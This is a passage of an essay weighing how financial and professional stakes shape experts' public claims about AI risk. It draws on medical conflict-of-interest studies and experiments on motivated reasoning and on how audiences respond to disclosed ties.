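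The companies' behavior when a warning works against their interests is better evidence. OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, both opposed SB 1047, although Altman had welcomed regulation a year earlier. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, after legislators had made many of the changes it wanted. Someone could sincerely believe in the danger and still think this bill was a bad one. Even so, Altman's warnings are weaker evidence of his willingness to accept limits than they seemed in 2023 and should not get the full weight of a statement against interest.

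### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton had worked at Google for ten years when he resigned in May 2023, aged 75. He told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did, and that part of him regretted his life's work. The article gave some readers the impression that he had left to criticise Google. He corrected this the same day, saying he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how his words affected the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

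This is some of the best evidence that a tie can influence what an expert says in public, because it comes from the expert himself and he had no grievance against his employer. He expected to be more careful while he worked at Google, without Google having to threaten him or tell him what to say.

However, he says he became alarmed while Google was still paying him, so the job affected what he said more than what he believed. He was also unusually free to leave because he was rich, famous and near the end of his career. A younger researcher with the same fears might have a mortgage and unvested shares.

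When researchers keep quiet out of consideration for their employer, they can distort public debate even if nobody lies. Suppose that 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are seriously worried and 30 of them keep quiet for this reason, while the 60 calm ones speak freely. The public then hears from 10 worried researchers and 60 calm ones, and may conclude that only one in seven is worried. The silence of a company's employees is therefore poor evidence that they are calm.

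When Hinton resigned from Google, he also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about the company, and that they would be more credible if he didn't work there.

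## How far financial ties predict published opinions in medicine

Medical researchers have compared what people publish, whereas AI surveys compare what researchers say in private. The medical researchers collect articles about a drug, sort them by whether they favour it, and check which authors received money from drug companies. Authors with these ties write more favourably on average. The gap looks widest in opinion pieces, which most closely resemble public statements about AI.

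### Guidelines, committees and commentaries

The broadest comparison is a systematic review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. It covers 21 studies of four kinds of document: guidelines that tell doctors how to treat a condition, reports of expert committees that advise regulators, opinion pieces (commentaries, editorials and letters), and narrative reviews, which summarise research without a systematic search.

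For each kind of document, they calculated a relative risk: the share of documents favouring the drug or device among those with a financial conflict of interest, divided by the share among those without one. They also calculated how many conflicted documents someone would have to read, instead of unconflicted ones, to find one extra favourable recommendation.

| Document | Number pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Number needed to read |
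|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 | 8.3 |
| All four combined | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 | 7.1 |

The figures for opinion pieces imply that roughly 27% of those without conflicts of interest were favourable, compared with 70% of those with conflicts. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that commentators have more room for interpretation than guideline panels, which increasingly follow standard methods. An investor writing on his own firm's website has even more room for interpretation.

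The estimate for opinion pieces is very imprecise. It comes from four studies that disagreed, and its confidence interval runs from slightly below no effect to more than a sevenfold difference. Only the combined result is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Fifteen of the 21 studies also compared documents that differed in other ways, such as which drug they discussed. If companies hire more consultants in fields where the drugs work well, ties and praise will be correlated even if no consultant is biased. But 11 studies relied entirely on authors' disclosures, so they probably counted some conflicted authors as unconflicted, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

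The largest dataset, covering 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, showed a smaller effect. Members with a financial conflict were 14% more likely to vote for approval (interval 7% to 21%). Committee members vote after discussing the evidence together, whereas a commentator can choose which evidence to mention.

Nejstgaard and colleagues also looked for effects of interests other than money, which matter here because Andreessen says that safety researchers have a professional interest in alarm. They found only one study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening about twice as often, but the interval (0.92 to 4.77) is again consistent with no effect. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so their interest is partly financial.

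Some medical journals no longer rely on disclosure alone. By 2020, The New England Journal of Medicine barred authors with more than $10,000 in relevant interests from writing editorials and narrative reviews. The Lancet did not accept commentaries from anyone who held shares in, worked for or sat on the board of a relevant company. A rule like The Lancet's would bar both Andreessen and LeCun from publishing commentaries on AI risk.

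### What a tie says about an author's position

In the mid-1990s, doctors argued about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs. Stelfox and colleagues (1998), in *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, collected English-language articles on the controversy published between March 1995 and September 1996. They classified each as supportive, neutral or critical, then asked the authors about their finances. They found that 96% of supportive authors had a financial relationship with a manufacturer of the drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones.

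Suppose a reader picks up an article that is equally likely to be supportive or critical, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the reader learns that the author has a tie, the odds that the article is supportive become

0.96 / 0.37 ≈ 2.6,

which is a probability of 72%. If the reader learns that the author has no tie, the odds become

0.04 / 0.63 ≈ 0.063,

a probability of 6%. The odds are therefore about 41 times higher with a tie than without one.

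Most of that difference comes from authors without ties. Finding a tie raises the probability that an author is a supporter only from 50% to 72%, because more than a third of the critics also had ties. Finding no tie is much more informative, because hardly any supporters lacked one. The ratio of 41 also depends heavily on those few supporters. If 8% of supporters had lacked ties instead of 4%, it would have been about 20.

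The critics do not seem to have worked for rival manufacturers. Only 43% had ties to any drug company, so at most about 6% had ties only to companies that did not make the disputed drugs.

None of this shows who was right about the drugs. Imagine 100 supportive and 100 critical authors with the same shares of ties.

| | Supportive | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to a manufacturer | 96 | 37 |
| No tie | 4 | 63 |

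If the drugs are safe, 96 of the 133 authors with ties are right (72%), compared with 4 of the 67 without ties (6%). If the drugs are dangerous, 37 of the 133 are right (28%), compared with 63 of the 67 (94%). The table is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the drugs are safe. Determining that requires evidence about the drugs, or at least a record of how often each group has been right before.

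### Two disputes with later evidence

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, is a useful case because better evidence arrived later. In 2007 an analysis of pooled trials found that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (Wang, McCoy and colleagues, 2010) examined articles that commented on this risk. According to The Independent's *Scientists' financial conflicts of interest may skew drug debate*, fewer than 30% of authors with links to the industry expressed unfavourable views of Avandia, and the drug's critics were largely free of identifiable conflicts. Of 29 articles strongly recommending the competing drug Actos as a replacement, 25 came from authors with links to Eli Lilly, which had helped to market it.

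Later evidence was more favorable to Avandia than its critics had expected. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes a long-term trial that found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs, and an independent re-examination, requested by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that confirmed this. Some doubt remains, because *Cardiovascular risk associated with the use of glitazones, metformin and sufonylureas* pooled observational studies and found results compatible with a risk about 10% higher than with Actos, though the studies varied widely. Still, a reader who had concluded from the financial ties that Avandia's defenders must be wrong would have been much too confident.

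*Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* (Fabbri, Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2021) examined a similar argument over varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. The study covered 221 opinion pieces and narrative reviews published between 2006 and 2019. Two people independently coded each article's position, and the team compared articles that disclosed drug company money with the rest. Nearly all the money came from Pfizer, the drug's manufacturer.

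| Position | Articles with ties | Other articles | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimised psychiatric risks | 33 of 49 (67%) | 16 of 82 (20%) | 8.5 |
| Minimised cardiovascular risks | 16 of 22 (73%) | 18 of 45 (40%) | 4.0 |
| Favoured the drug overall | 67 of 80 (84%) | 55 of 141 (39%) | 8.1 |

These differences are large, and none is likely to be due to chance. Only one of the 80 articles with ties was negative about the drug overall. However, the coders could see the disclosures as they read, which may have affected how they classified borderline articles.

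Some evidence also supported the authors who minimised the psychiatric risks. The FDA added its most prominent kind of warning about those risks in 2009 but removed it in 2016, after a large trial suggested that the risk was lower than people had suspected. Manufacturers ran the trial at the FDA's request, and critics at an FDA hearing objected that it was too small to detect differences in rare but serious harms.

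### Company-funded trials

Companies also pay for some of the studies that opinion pieces interpret. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

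Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. The bias must therefore have come from something these checks miss, rather than from sloppy trials. A company could, for example, compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's and otherwise run the trial well. An AI developer could bias its results in a similar way by choosing safety tests that its model is likely to pass.

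Funding from a competitor can make results less favourable to a product. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of Avandia and Actos, found less favourable results when a competitor sponsored the trial. LeCun is now in a comparable position when he assesses language models.

Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions were 17% less likely to agree with a study's own results when industry had paid for it. Comparing conclusions with results is a particularly good way to detect bias because it requires no theory about the authors' motives. Independent experts can also re-examine the data, as they did for the long-term Avandia trial. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe come with no such results or data, so they can't be checked in these ways.

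### Why authors with ties write more favourably

Money may have changed what these authors thought, but there are other explanations. Fabbri and colleagues point out that companies may prefer to fund people who already like their products. They also mention selective citation. An earlier study of reviews of influenza treatments found that the references a review cited and omitted were enough to predict its conclusions. Selective citation would help explain how people reading the same literature reach opposite positions, but someone may cite selectively because of money, prior belief or both.

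Authors with ties may also know more. A company developing a drug has good reason to consult the specialists who treat the most patients, and those specialists may favour the drug because they have seen it work. Fabbri and colleagues adjusted for whether articles appeared before or after the FDA's reversal. The odds ratio for psychiatric risks rose slightly, to 10.5, so timing does not explain the association. But a single adjusted figure cannot show whether the gap narrowed once everyone had access to the new trial, as one would expect if authors with ties had merely been better informed.

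If money were the cause, one might expect more money to have a larger effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between documents in which most authors had conflicts and those in which only a minority did, but they had too little data to draw a firm conclusion. One paid lead author may also influence a document more than several paid junior ones.

The choice between these explanations makes a great difference to how far a reader should discount a claim. In the model used earlier, b is the chance that a speaker would assert something whatever the evidence showed. Suppose that, without their ties, the varenicline authors would have minimised the psychiatric risks as often as everyone else did, 20% of the time. They actually did so 67% of the time, so

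b + 0.20(1 − b) = 0.67,

which gives b ≈ 0.59. A claim that would raise a listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.80 if it came from a disinterested expert would then raise it only to about 0.58.

Suppose instead that Pfizer had hired people who already thought the drug was safe. Their ties would not have affected what they wrote, so b would be 0 and the listener's belief should rise to 0.80, but only if the listener would have come across the author anyway. If the company finds the one expert in ten who likes its product and pays to send that expert to conferences, the audience hears an opinion the company selected, which gives them very little evidence about the product.

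Surveys of published articles, however many they include, can't show whether financial ties change people's opinions or whether people who already hold those opinions are more likely to acquire the ties. That requires an experiment in which researchers decide who gets a financial stake. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* strongly encourages readers to look for conflicts of interest, but acknowledges that their influence on recommendations is uncertain.

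### Company money in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) is the best-known study of technology companies' money in universities. Abdalla and Abdalla searched for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, to 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found that 77 had received such money and 72 had not, and could not tell for the other 118.

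In the paper's main result, 52% of professors with known funding had taken money from these companies. Funding was unknown for another 118 professors, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Among professors with known funding, 58% of those who had published on the ethics of AI had received company money, as had 58% of those working on AI in general (48 of 83), so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists.

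Abdalla and Abdalla then used a wider definition that also counted company funding during a professor's graduate training and any past work for the companies, including internships. By this definition, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a tie. Ties this common are nearly useless for predicting opinions, because only one researcher without a tie is left for comparison. By contrast, Stelfox could compare supporters with critics because many critics had no ties.

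Abdalla and Abdalla compare these companies with the tobacco industry, and say they do so partly to provoke a negative gut reaction. They do not claim to have proved that the companies were trying to influence academics. Historians know what tobacco companies wanted from the scientists they funded because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable collection for technology companies. They also describe Google itself questioning the motives behind a campaign group's critical research because the group had received money from Oracle, a competitor.

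For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with none.

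This doesn't show that company money made the papers influential, since companies may choose researchers who are already successful. Funding also accounts for only about 1.8% of the variation in citations, which is the square of the reported correlation of 0.133. The paper mistakenly gives the figure as 13.3%. It also describes company-funded research as increasingly insular because such research cites other company-funded work more than average, but by the same measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers were even more insular.

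Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract whatever it concludes about risk. Hagendorff and Meding came slightly closer to measuring content by counting papers that used words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "AI safety". The share that did so differed by only about 3 percentage points between industry and academic papers. But a paper can mention safety to dismiss it, so this is weak evidence of its authors' opinions.

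None of these studies compares what AI researchers with and without company funding conclude about catastrophic risk. The surveys by Field and Pew Research Center compare opinions only by employer, so the claim that industry money makes AI researchers skeptical lacks the kind of direct support that Stelfox and Fabbri provided for drugs.

The closest parallel from another technology is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), which found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of the papers with ties did not disclose them, and they were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. If something similar happens in AI, comparing papers' conclusions would miss part of the influence, because papers on the questions most inconvenient to industry might never be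 written.

A research team could still apply Fabbri's method to AI. It could collect several hundred opinion pieces about SB 1047, remove names and disclosures, and have coders classify each piece's position before anyone looked up the writers' financial ties. The bill would suit this well because so many people wrote about the same proposal within a few months. The team would have to count grants from funders worried about AI risk as well as shares in AI companies, or it would find bias on only one side.

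## Experiments on whether a stake changes belief

Comparing articles about SB 1047 would separate influence from self-selection no better than the studies of drugs did. An experiment can separate the two by randomly choosing who has something to gain. If researchers toss a coin for each of 200 people to decide who receives shares, both groups should start with similar opinions. Any later difference too large to be luck must come from the shares or from something that came with them.

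Researchers cannot randomly assign people jobs at Meta or billion-dollar funds, so they assign smaller stakes, such as a side in a mock lawsuit or $50 worth of shares.

### Reading a case after taking a side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 people the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. Each person played one of the two parties. Before negotiating, they wrote down what settlement they thought was fair and how much they expected a judge to award. They could earn money for accurate predictions.

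Everyone read the same case papers, but some people learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading and others only afterwards. On average, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $18,555 more than defendants did when they learned their sides first, but only $6,936 more when they learned them afterwards. Among the pairs who learned their sides first, 28% failed to negotiate a settlement, compared with 6% of the others.

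By the time they made their predictions, both groups had the same roles, information and interest in winning. If plaintiffs had been exaggerating to help their case, those who learned their side late could have exaggerated just as much. The extra $11,600 suggests that knowing their side changed how people read the papers. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information and report that training negotiators to resist it can produce more settlements.

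Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and largely reproduced its results. Both experiments used an ambiguous case and a role that lasted one session. They show that an interest can bias a reader within an hour or so, but they don't show how the bias develops over years.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

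Competitive debaters are a harder test, because they know that chance decides which side they argue and they regularly defend opinions they don't hold. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the topic and their side. Just before the debate, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. More accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

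Debaters rated statements that helped their side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. Since those were other people's debates, this wasn't just confidence in their own speaking. When they divided money between charities related to the topic before the debate, the difference between the two sides was small enough to be chance.

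The debaters' views moved only slightly closer after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. Their gap on factual questions was still about 5 points after the debate, and about four-fifths of that remained the next day. Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize from €5 to €50 for some questions, but this made no clear difference. Neutral judges who answered the same questions had about a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with 65% for the debaters, so the bias cost a debater about €2 on average on a €50 question.

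The more experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much bias in their confidence. The judges, who were also experienced debaters, predicted the bias quite well, which suggests that people can know about this bias and still have it.

The debaters' beliefs shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average effect across their three measures was only 21% of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that journals may have favored striking results and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people are easy to sway. They also appear to overstate the effect in the mock lawsuit, because the $25,491 they list for the judge's award is the sum of the gaps in the two groups, not the difference between them. They say the 2019 replication found about half the original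 effect, which is probably too low for the same reason.

### Shares that changed votes

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) tested the effect of owning financial assets on 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. The researchers assigned 1,036 of them to receive shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100, and the other 309 to receive nothing. Participants who received assets could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week, and lost that tenth if they made no decision. They answered questions about politics in separate anonymous surveys, and hardly any guessed that the study was related to the election.

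Of the participants assigned to receive assets, 30.9% voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians, compared with 24.8% of the others. Right-wing parties received 31.2% of the vote in the first group and 35.8% in the second. After adjusting for earlier votes and personal characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimate that the offer of assets raised the left's share by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10. They estimate that it lowered the right's share by about 4 points, but this result could more easily be due to chance.

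The new investors don't seem to have voted for their own profit, although moves towards peace tend to raise share prices in the region. Jha and Shayo had closed about a third of the portfolios before election day, and the effect on those people was at least as large. People with $100 in assets did not respond significantly more than people with $50. Anyone who thought about it would also have realised that one vote among several million couldn't affect the value of their shares.

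The participants seem to have learned something. They followed more financial news, knew more about the stock market's recent performance and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. Their opinions on inequality and privatisation did not move to the left. The effect on their voting intentions was still detectable a year later.

A stake can therefore change someone's opinions by leading them to learn about a subject, and the new opinions may be better informed. The experiment can't separate the effect of owning assets from the effect of checking and trading them each week, because the control group did neither. It also included an unusually large number of swing voters, whose opinions may be easier to change.

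The result also weakens the earlier test of whether a view survives a change in financial interest. These voters kept their new opinions after their shares were gone. LeCun's job at Meta could likewise have helped form an opinion that he kept after leaving.

### Owners who overreact to bad news

*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) shows that ownership does not always make people optimistic. In the experiment, participants bought three of six imaginary goods that looked identical at the start, so their choice was effectively random. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising in price in every round. Participants watched all six prices for 15 rounds and estimated these chances, with a $1 bonus if a randomly chosen estimate was close enough. The result was the same when the researchers assigned the goods.

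When a good had gained more than 20%, owners rated its chance of rising about 5 points higher than people who had seen the same prices but did not own it. When it had lost value, owners rated that chance about 2 points lower. People's beliefs about goods they did not own stayed close to what the price history justified. Hartzmark and colleagues limited their main analysis to 410 of 598 participants, excluding people whose answers suggested that they hadn't understood the market. The pattern was similar but less clear with everyone included.

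If owners simply believed what they wanted to believe, they would have been more hopeful about their goods after losses as well as gains. Hartzmark and colleagues attribute the overreaction to attention. When the researchers directed people's attention to goods they did not own, by asking only about those goods, people overreacted to news about them in much the same way.

An AI investor who behaved like the experiment's participants would be more pessimistic than an outsider after bad news. Andreessen's steady optimism doesn't fit that pattern, though the experiment concerned beliefs about prices, not about whether a product was dangerous.

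### Auditors and advisers

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five imaginary cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor.

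Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Given how much individual auditors varied, the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points. The auditors' own valuations also favored the company that had supposedly hired them, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The stake was very weak, since the client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

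In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues asked people who were not auditors to advise the buyer or seller of a company. The advisers first gave a public valuation, which they had reason to slant towards their client. They then gave a private one to the experimenter, who paid them for coming close to impartial experts' valuation. The private valuations were biased too, which suggests that the advisers believed what they had said in public.

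Commissions can have a similar effect. Schwardmann and colleagues describe a 900-person experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, in which advisers earned a commission for recommending a particular one of two investments. Advisers who knew about the commission before they read about the investments were 34 percentage points more likely than those who found out afterwards to think the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission. The mock lawsuit made a similar comparison. In a smaller experiment by Chen and Gesche, a commission made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose the commission-paying investment for themselves.

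A stake can also bias opinions about regulation. Carnegie Mellon University describes research, by a team that included Loewenstein, in which physicians and financial planners showed bias when they judged policies meant to regulate their own behavior. The idea came from hearing doctors object to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest rules and wondering how those objections would sound if the rules applied to a different profession.

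### How a stake can produce a sincere belief

These experiments suggest how motivated reasoning could work, although none of them tested the whole process at once.

A stake first affects attention, giving someone a reason to notice news about a subject and think about it more often. This can help, as it probably did for the Israeli voters who started following the economy, but it can also make recent events seem more important than they are.

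A person's role also affects which evidence they look for. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that people negotiating wages favored their own side when judging what was fair and remembered the facts selectively.

Next, people test unwelcome evidence more strictly. Suppose a reader finds ten equally strong studies of whether an AI system is safe, five on each side. Each favourable study should double the odds that the system is safe, and each unfavourable one should halve them. A reader who starts at 50% and accepts all ten ends at 50%. Now suppose the reader would like the system to be safe, examines the unfavourable studies closely and finds real flaws in two of them. The favourable studies have flaws too, but the reader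 doesn't look for them. That leaves five favourable studies and three unfavourable ones, so the odds become

2⁵ / 2³ = 4,

which is a probability of 80%. The reader has not lied and could defend both rejections in front of any expert. The mistake was to examine only half of the evidence properly, which is hard to notice from the inside.

An uneven search produces a sincere belief unless the reader corrects for it, and people usually don't correct enough. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the debaters' lopsided lists of arguments accounted for 44% of the shift in their confidence but only 14% of the shift in their beliefs about facts. Most of the shift in factual beliefs must have come from something else, perhaps how they judged each argument or wanting their side to be right.

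Believing a claim may also help people persuade others of it. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020) describes an experiment in which people who learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well on a test became more confident that they had. They backed this confidence with bets, and more confident people were more persuasive. Founders who spend months raising money have a similar reason to believe their own pitch.

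Interests can therefore affect honest people, so someone who is affected isn't necessarily lying. The debaters leaned towards their own side even though they could have earned more by being accurate. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising it.

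### Are the effects large enough?

The auditors' results can give a rough value for b, the chance that a speaker would assert something whatever the evidence showed. Treat those working for the investor as disinterested. They approved the accounts 21% of the time and the company's auditors did so 29% of the time, so

b + 0.21(1 − b) = 0.29,

which gives b ≈ 0.10. In the earlier model, a b of that size leaves the listener's belief at 0.75 instead of 0.80. That is a much smaller discount than the one for the articles about varenicline, where b was 0.59 if the authors' ties explained the whole difference. The larger figure may include self-selection, but the authors also had real money at stake.

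Even a shift as large as the debaters' is far too small to explain near certainty. Their 7-point gap is between people on opposite sides, and both sides moved about equally, so each moved roughly 3.6 points from neutral. A move from 50% to 53.6% multiplies the odds by about 1.16. If a stake reduced the odds of an AI catastrophe by the same factor, someone who would otherwise have put the chance at 10% would put it at about 9%. To go from 10% to 0.01%, which is close to LeCun's "effectively zero", the odds would have to fall by a factor of about 1,100.

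Many small shifts could add up to a large one. If the same influence acted separately on 49 pieces of evidence over the years, its effects would multiply to a factor of roughly 1,100. LeCun has argued for his position in public for seven years, whereas the debaters had 15 minutes with theirs. Someone in his situation also has colleagues who agree, a reputation to protect and many chances to choose what to read next. But nobody has shown that small biases accumulate like this. People might grow more careful with practice, as the experienced debaters did about facts, or they might already be so certain that their beliefs can't shift much further.

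A larger fortune also may not have a larger effect. Doubling the Israeli voters' assets made little difference. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people told others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than unpaid participants did, on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to say something untrue, so people didn't need to believe it. The experiment had only 20 people in each group and concerned a trivial belief, but it gives some reason not to assume that b rises steadily with wealth.

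Field evidence suggests that larger and longer-lasting stakes can change beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study in which some squatters received legal title to their land almost at random, and those who did became more favourable to free markets. They also cite research in which financial advisers put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earned commissions for selling, which they probably would not have done if they had known the funds were bad. However, the advisers chose their profession, so self-selection may explain part of their enthusiasm.

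None of these experiments used a question like whether AI will cause human extinction. The debaters' bias varied widely by topic, and on some topics it was absent or slightly reversed, so the average bias on other topics is a poor guide to the bias on this one. People can dispute nearly every piece of evidence about extinction, so motivated reasoning could easily shape their views, but people with nothing to gain could also honestly disagree.

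The same process can affect people who warn about AI. A safety researcher may depend on grants from a foundation concerned about extinction, and may have given up a better-paid career for this work. They could read the ten studies in the earlier example, find real flaws in two of the favourable ones and end at 20% instead of 80%. A safety researcher has far less money at stake than Andreessen, but these experiments don't establish that the researcher's bias would be smaller. The debaters had no financial stake in which side was right, and the auditors had only an imaginary client.

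## How audiences respond when a tie is pointed out

Listeners can also misjudge how much a stake matters. It may shift an expert's opinion only slightly, but an audience that hears about it might dismiss the expert completely or disregard the stake. Experiments have found that audiences discount the expert's opinion heavily in some settings and hardly at all in others.

### Attacking the scientist or the study

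Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared several ways of attacking a scientific claim. They ran the same experiment on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from across the country. Each person read 12 invented or obscure claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers, each attributed to a named scientist. Six claims stood alone, and each of the other six was followed by a one-sentence criticism of a different kind. People rated their attitude to every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose).

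| Criticism | Shift against the claim, students | Shift against the claim, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist made up data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist made up data for an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial tie, such as consulting for the manufacturer | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
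| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Barnes and colleagues found that a conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the evidence or fraud. They had expected the flaw to do more damage than the conflict of interest. The differences among the top four rows could be due to chance.

Readers in the experiment had to take the scientists' results on trust, with no argument to check, so it was reasonable to care who was paying the scientists. But readers should usually have discounted a cancer study more for lacking a control group than for being run by a paid consultant. Without a control group, a study is very weak evidence whoever ran it, while a consultant's study may be sound. Readers also almost ignored the charge of sloppiness, although a careless scientist can be wrong as easily as a paid one.

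The experiment can't show whether participants discounted the scientist's claims too much overall when told of a tie, because Barnes and colleagues did not ask them what they believed before they heard from the scientist.

### Doctors and drug company money

Doctors have more training in judging evidence than most readers. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American internists each read summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, based on factors such as randomisation, blinding and dropout rates, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Some summaries did not mention funding, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, as the funder, and some named a drug company that also had a financial tie to the lead author.

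The doctors recognised rigour and were more willing to prescribe drugs from the better trials, but company funding lowered their opinion of a trial whatever its design. According to the results quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*, naming a company as the funder, compared with not mentioning funding, cut the odds that a doctor would see the trial as highly rigorous by 37%, have confidence in its results by 29% and be willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. If half of the doctors would otherwise have been willing to prescribe the drug, a 32% cut in the odds would lower that share to about 40%. The gap between company and NIH funding was larger than the gap between company funding and no mention of funding.

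Kesselheim's team thought that a trial's methods should matter more than its funding, and they worried that even large, well-designed trials lost credibility, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). However, readers can't see everything that affects a trial's quality. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives the examples of withheld data, unpublished negative findings and ghostwritten papers. If these are more common in company research, it is rational to trust that research less, though nobody knows by how much. Lundh and colleagues found that company trials pass the usual checks for bias and still favour the product, which supports the doctors' caution. David Gorski, the surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, concluded that the doctors were about right or slightly too suspicious.

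Two later experiments found no clear discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of a real company-funded trial. Doctors who read about both the funding and the authors' conflicts of interest rated their confidence in the conclusions 0.4 points lower, on a 0-to-10 scale, than doctors who read about neither. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The team had planned the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a discount like the one Kesselheim found.

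Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those who read that a company had paid for the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it at 4.76, a difference well within chance. Yet when the researchers asked the same psychiatrists afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, their average agreement was 8.0 out of 10.

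The results may differ because Kesselheim's doctors read three summaries with different funding statements, which made the funding easy to notice, while the French and Dutch doctors read only one. If so, a disclosure at the foot of an article may have very little effect on readers, while an opponent who talks only about the author's shares may influence them a great deal. None of these experiments tested that directly.

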